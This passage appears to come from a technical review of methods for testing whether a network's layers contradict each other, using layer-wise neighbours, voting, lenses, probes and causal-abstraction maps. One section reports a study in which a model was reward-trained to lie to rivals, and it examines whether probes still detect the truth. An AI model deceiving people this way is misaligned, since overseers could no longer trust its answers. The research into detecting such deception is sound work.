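In simplified form, the first network computes g(|x|, y), where x is the horizontal distance from the middle, so one rule draws both halves. The second network has one rule for the left and another for the right. The two networks produce the same value at every pixel, but changing one of the second network's rules doesn't change the other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations give the same outputs on the available data but respond differently to interventions. Fracture should therefore produce only different encodings where training has covered both contexts, but opposite answers where training data are sparse and one of the pieces is wrong.

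These networks are a poor stand-in for a language model in one important respect. The trained network had to draw only one skull, and its training data covered every pixel of both halves, so it gained nothing from learning that skulls are symmetric. The bred network also came from a long series of images that people picked because they liked them, and symmetry appeared well before the skull. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but they leave that experiment to others. They have a better answer to the objection that the disorder only reflects the choice of coordinates, because the disorder remained when they examined other combinations of neurons and changed the weights in random directions.

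Their examples from large models are suggestive at best. In all three attempts at each sum, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. These answers are inconsistent, but they aren't the clear evidence of fracture that Kumar and colleagues take them to be, because a single adding mechanism could also fail if the animal words disturbed its input. GPT-4 got both sums right, but this doesn't show whether it uses one mechanism, because two separate mechanisms that both work would give the same answers.

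## What would a sound test of inconsistency look like?

A sound test would first check that two readings track the same concept, then count their disagreement as a conflict only if it exceeds the readings' ordinary errors. Most tests that compare layers skip the first step because their designers wanted to catch wrong answers, and disagreement between layers can help with that even if the layers don't contradict each other. Test designers must also decide how freely to translate one layer's activations into another's, which is hard because almost every network fails if the translation is too restricted and every network passes if it is unrestricted.

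### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, checked an image classifier's answers against its training images. For a new image, their method finds the k training images with the closest activations at each layer and looks up their labels. For each possible label j, it counts the neighbours with a different label:

α(j) = number of neighbours, across all layers, whose label is not j

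To judge whether this count is high, the method compares it with the counts for a separate set of calibration images, each scored with its true label:

p(j) = share of calibration images whose count is at least α(j)

The method outputs the label with the highest p, and that value is the answer's credibility. Its confidence is 1 minus the second-highest p.

Suppose k is 5, the network has three layers, and it labels a photograph of a zebra "horse":

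| Layer | Labels of the five neighbours | Not "zebra" | Not "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 zebras, 1 horse | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 zebras, 2 horses | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 zebra, 4 horses | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 7 | 8 |

If one of 20 calibration images has a count of 7 and the others have lower counts, p is 0.05 for "zebra" and 0 for "horse". The method changes the answer to "zebra", with a confidence of 100% because no other label fits better, but a credibility of only 5% because "zebra" also fits badly.

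Low credibility doesn't always indicate a conflict. If the layers had 3, 2 and 2 zebras among their neighbours, and the rest were a mixture of horses, donkeys and cows, the count for "zebra" would also be 7, even though "zebra" would be the most common label at every layer. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to keep the layers' results separate instead of adding them up.

The neighbour method works well on unfamiliar inputs. When Papernot and McDaniel showed pictures of letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average credibility was 6%, while the network gave its top answer an average probability of 33%. They also tested digits with small alterations designed to cause errors, two kinds of which each reduced the network's accuracy to 0.7%. The method raised accuracy to 94.4% for one kind but only 16.8% for the other.

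A misclassified image need not start out in the correct class. The pixels of a zebra on grass may be closest to those of a horse on grass, in which case no layer ever classed the image as a zebra. Misclassification therefore doesn't prove that some layer moved the image to the wrong class, as Papernot and McDaniel conclude from the premise that every such image starts out in the correct one.

Agreement between layers can also come from the input. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applied a similar check to a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Neighbours matched the model's answer 88.5% of the time at the first layer and 93.6% at the last, but neighbours in the raw data already matched it 81.7% of the time.

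### Letting the layers vote

SelfChecker, which Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, estimates how densely each class's training images fill each part of a layer's activation space. It places a small bell curve on every training activation and adds up the curves for each class. At each selected layer, it then assigns a new image to the class with the highest density at that image's activation. If the assigned class differs from the network's answer in at least half of these layers, SelfChecker raises a provisional alarm, which a second vote can confirm or cancel.

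SelfChecker selects layers by trying every combination on a validation set, separately for each class the network might predict. A network with 20 layers has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 combinations, so some will do well by luck. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured the results on different images. On average, SelfChecker raised an alarm for 60.56% of wrong answers and 2.04% of correct ones. ConfidNet, a rival method that uses only late representations, caught 54.30% of wrong answers and raised about twice as many false alarms.

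On one network that sorted photographs into ten classes, SelfChecker caught 49.30% of the errors (about 386 of 783) and raised false alarms on 1.16% of the correct answers (107 of 9,217). About 78% of its alarms were therefore justified. These alarms don't measure how often layers conflict, because SelfChecker's layer selection favours layers whose disagreement predicts errors and tends to drop those that disagree harmlessly. *Prophecy* (2025) uses a similar vote, based on rules extracted from each layer's activations, and outputs "uncertain" when the vote is tied.

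Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*. They used the logit lens to decode a "true" or "false" answer from every layer and computed

internal consistency = earlier layers whose answer matches the final one / all earlier layers

The first step was to correct a miscalibration. On one set of logic questions, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question, so each layer's answers were adjusted to be half "true" and half "false".

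They then sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question and weighted each chain's vote by its internal consistency. For example, if three chains end in "true" with a consistency of 0.55 each and two end in "false" with 0.875 each, "false" wins 1.75 to 1.65. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on four sets of questions.

| Model | Single chain | Ordinary vote | Weighted vote | Weighted vote, tuned layers |
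|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 63.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 76.1 | 76.8 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.6 | 81.1 |

Xie and colleagues report improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 points over a single chain. The gain over an ordinary vote, which ignores the layers, is only 0.6 to 1.7 points. The last column uses layer weights tuned on 500 separate questions from each set. Weights tuned on one set worked almost equally well on the others, so the useful layers seem to be similar across these tasks.

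Low internal consistency is a poor sign of contradiction, since step-by-step reasoning lowered it while improving accuracy. The measure also counts every layer as "true" or "false", even one that has not yet formed an answer. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) reports that when the logit lens covers the whole vocabulary, its top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word rather than one of the possible answers.

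### Do wrong answers look different inside?

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, found only small differences between right and wrong answers. They used the tuned lens to track the probability of each model's final answer through its layers. In all five models, this probability rose abruptly at about the same depth whether the answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. The correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and question set, but below 0.3 in 58 of them. This is compatible with the modest gains from weighted voting, since a weak signal can still improve a vote. However, the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it may have hidden some differences.

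Some newer methods measure changes that need not be conflicts at all. Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, have a model generate several possible continuations and choose the one with the highest

score = log(probability) − α × (average cosine distance between neighbouring middle layers)

where α sets the size of the penalty. On questions that invite common misconceptions, a variant of this method raised one model's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by 12.39 points over ordinary generation, but by only 1.57 over the best competing method. The penalty may be useful, but it applies equally to a layer that reverses an answer and to one that stores the same answer in different coordinates.

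*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) comes closer to measuring conflict. Its method flags a layer when its change to the predicted word probabilities opposes the previous layer's change. But late layers also correct mistakes, so such a reversal may be an improvement.

It's also unclear which layers best reveal an error. *DRIFT* (2026) often detected false answers better from middle layers than from the last one, while *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) found the clearest difference at the last layer. Both results may be right, because *DRIFT* trained a classifier on activations and the other paper decoded them into words. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, tested several rules for choosing a layer and found that none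 worked well across models and tasks. They propose a new rule based on how many independent directions the activations vary in.

A perfectly consistent model can still be wrong. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on eye charts on which every symbol pointed the same way. The least accurate model, Gemini in its fast mode, reported the same direction for all the symbols on a chart 96% of the time. Conversely, *When Shallow Wins* (2026) classifies 249 of a model's 305 correct answers as the result of inconsistent computation.

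### How much translation is fair?

Layers can store the same concept in different coordinates, so a fair comparison has to allow some translation. At one extreme, Nicolson and colleagues' strict definition requires a fixed step at one layer to match a fixed step at a later one, and almost no nonlinear network meets it. (Their TCAV layer consistency score avoids this problem by comparing only the signs of a concept's influence.)

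The opposite extreme is to allow any function as the translation, which makes the test trivial for two layers of one network. The layers in between compute the later layer's activations from the earlier layer's, so they already form a perfect translation, regardless of what the two layers represent.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about causal abstraction, the framework that Geiger and colleagues use to decide whether a network follows a given procedure. Researchers choose an invertible function, the alignment map, that translates a layer's activation into a code with a separate slot for each variable in the procedure. They run the network on two inputs, copy one slot from the second input's code into the first's, translate the result back into an activation, and run the remaining layers. The map's score is the share of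 cases in which the network then gives the answer the procedure would give after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for any network and any procedure that meet five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
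3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the procedure's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets the map work like a lookup table, identifying the input from its activation and filling the slots with the values the procedure would have. The third lets the reverse translation turn any altered code into an activation that produces the required answer. Because the map carries out the procedure itself, a perfect score is no evidence of how the network solves the task.

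The experiments dropped the theorem's last assumption. The task was to complete prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". A nonlinear map scored 100% on Pythia models with random weights, although these models could not do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, a sufficiently complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while a linear map's score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

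However, the theorem only shows that a perfect map exists, not that researchers can find one that works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested the nonlinear map on names it had not been trained on, it scored low. Testing on new content is therefore a good way to detect maps that only memorise.

A linear map is a sensible default, but it can still mislead. With 4,096 coordinates and 500 training examples, a linear probe can usually fit even random labels. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link unrelated features and so imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Simple rotations carried less risk of this but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

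*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that don't stretch any direction, so a map can't amplify a faint signal. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no pretrained language model that had been shown to represent a causal variable nonlinearly. So it seems reasonable to start with linear maps and allow more complex ones only if they do better than linear maps on new content and fail on a network with random weights.

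### One probe, two meanings

Limiting the translation does not establish what information a probe detects. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite.

| Speaker | True bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
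| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking the truth or the required answer, because the two labels are identical there. With rivals they are opposites, so for any such probe

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the required answer = 1

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or reversed the truth.

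The choice of training data also makes the layers appear to conflict. The probes trained only on allies ranked the bit correctly at some earlier layers but backwards at the last layer. The probes trained on both groups ranked it perfectly from layer 4 to the end.

The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two meanings may not account for all of the improvement. They also needed labelled lies, which researchers may not have. Because the prompt states the bit, the probes may have read a copy of it. In another version, where an instructed model had to work out the bit from a comparison, the mixed probe performed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. That delay makes simple copying less likely, but this model didn't lie reliably.

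Retraining a probe for every condition can cause a similar problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a fixed probe trained on a separate reference instruction stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one variant, both probes were perfect on allies, but on rivals the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Researchers should report results from both kinds of probe, because a fixed probe isn't always better. When one trained on the stated bit was tested on the inferred bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

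A sound test deals with ambiguous labels by including cases where the possible meanings give different answers. For the zebra probe, the striped deckchair is one such case. Text examples include "zebra crossing", which doesn't refer to the animal, and a description of a striped wild horse that never uses the word "zebra".

### Controls for the probe and the comparison

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise. For animals, a researcher might put zebras, cats and trout in one arbitrary group and horses, dogs and salmon in another, then train the same kind of probe to tell the groups apart. If the probe separates these groups as well as it detects zebras, its success with zebras is little evidence of how the layer organises animals. Probes trained on a network with random weights and on the raw input provide two further baselines.

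A second decoder can expose a faulty reading. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) checked whether the logit lens and other decoders agreed on when a model had reached the right answer. The logit lens agreed with the tuned lens more than 99% of the time, but with Patchscopes only about 75% of the time. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a new prompt for the model to put into words. In nearly all the disagreements, it found the right answer when the logit lens did not. The agreement with the tuned lens is weaker evidence, since the two lenses work in much the same way.

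Researchers should choose the layers before the experiment or on separate data, and test enough of them. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) planned in advance to compare the depths at which probes for reasoning and retrieval first became useful. But the plan covered only five depths, the results fell on three of them, and the project's own audit judged the comparison fragile.

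Every comparison also needs a noise floor, which is how much the results differ when nothing relevant has changed. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) compared the nearest neighbours of inputs in two types of language model and repeated each comparison on five batches. The scores had an average standard deviation of about 0.01, so a difference of that size between two pairs of layers would mean little. For answers, researchers can measure the noise floor by rewording a question without changing its modality, a baseline that the render-equivalence rate lacks.

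Unreliable probes raise the noise floor further. If two probes have accuracies q₁ and q₂ and make independent errors on a yes-or-no question, they disagree at a rate of

q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)

Two probes with 90% accuracy would disagree on 18% of inputs even if the layers never conflicted. With 98% accuracy, the rate would be about 4%.

Finally, a sound test needs an intervention to show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In Jayabahu's reward-trained Gemma model, pushing activations along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, although the probe detected the truth perfectly. Pushes of the same size in random directions provide a baseline. The push should be no larger than the natural differences in activations between inputs.

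### A protocol for one concept

The following protocol combines these methods but is not a published standard. It tests the concept "zebra" at layers 10, 20 and 30 of a model that accepts photographs and text.

1. **Define the concept.** List other properties the probes might track, such as stripes, grassland or the word "zebra", and collect cases that separate each of them from the animal.
2. **Divide the data.** Use separate examples to train the probes, set their cut-offs and run the final test. Reserve some kinds of content, such as drawings, for the final test alone.
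3. **Train six linear probes.** There is one for each layer and modality. Also apply each photograph probe to text, first unchanged and then with a new cut-off.
4. **Check the probes.** Compare them with control tasks, a random network and the raw input. Reject any probe that fails on the cases from step 1.
5. **Measure the noise floor.** Retrain each probe on different examples, crop the photographs differently and reword the text. Record how often the verdicts and the model's answers change.
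6. **Compare the readings.** There are three pairs of layers within each modality and three pairs of modalities at the same layer, so nine comparisons in all. With so many, the threshold for each should be stricter than for a single test.
7. **Intervene.** Push activations along each probe's direction by a natural amount and check whether the model's answer to "Is there a zebra?" changes as expected.

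| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Two checked probes give opposite verdicts on the same input more often than noise and probe errors predict, and both directions affect the answer | Conflict between readings |
| The model recognises the content in both modalities, but its answers differ more often than after rewording | Conflict between answers |
| The directions differ, but the verdicts and answers match | Mere difference |
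| A photograph probe ranks text correctly but needs a new cut-off, and the answers match | Mere difference |
| Each probe follows a different property from step 1 | Faulty probe |
| A probe does no better than its controls | Faulty probe |
| A probe's AUROC is near 0.5 | No reading, so nothing to contradict |
| The verdicts are opposite, but at least one direction has no effect on the answer | Undecided |

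If the answers are wrong but no readings conflict, the final logit margin can help distinguish miscalibration, misalignment and absence.

Researchers must look for conflicts on a different kind of input from the one they used to check the probes. Otherwise, they could reject any probe that disagrees with another and would never find a conflict. Suppose the photograph probes at layers 20 and 30 are both 97% accurate, so independent errors would make them disagree on about 6% of inputs. They disagree on 40% of the reserved zebra drawings, with the layer 20 probe outputting "zebra" and the layer 30 probe outputting "no zebra". Both probes' directions affect the model's answers about photographs, and pushing the drawings' representations towards "zebra" at layer 30 changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes".

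This counts as a conflict under the protocol, but one more check could overturn that result. The researcher could train a new probe at layer 30 on photographs and some of the drawings, then test it on the remaining drawings. If it classifies them correctly and its direction affects the answer at least as strongly, the original probe was probably tracking "photographed zebra", and the two layers agree.
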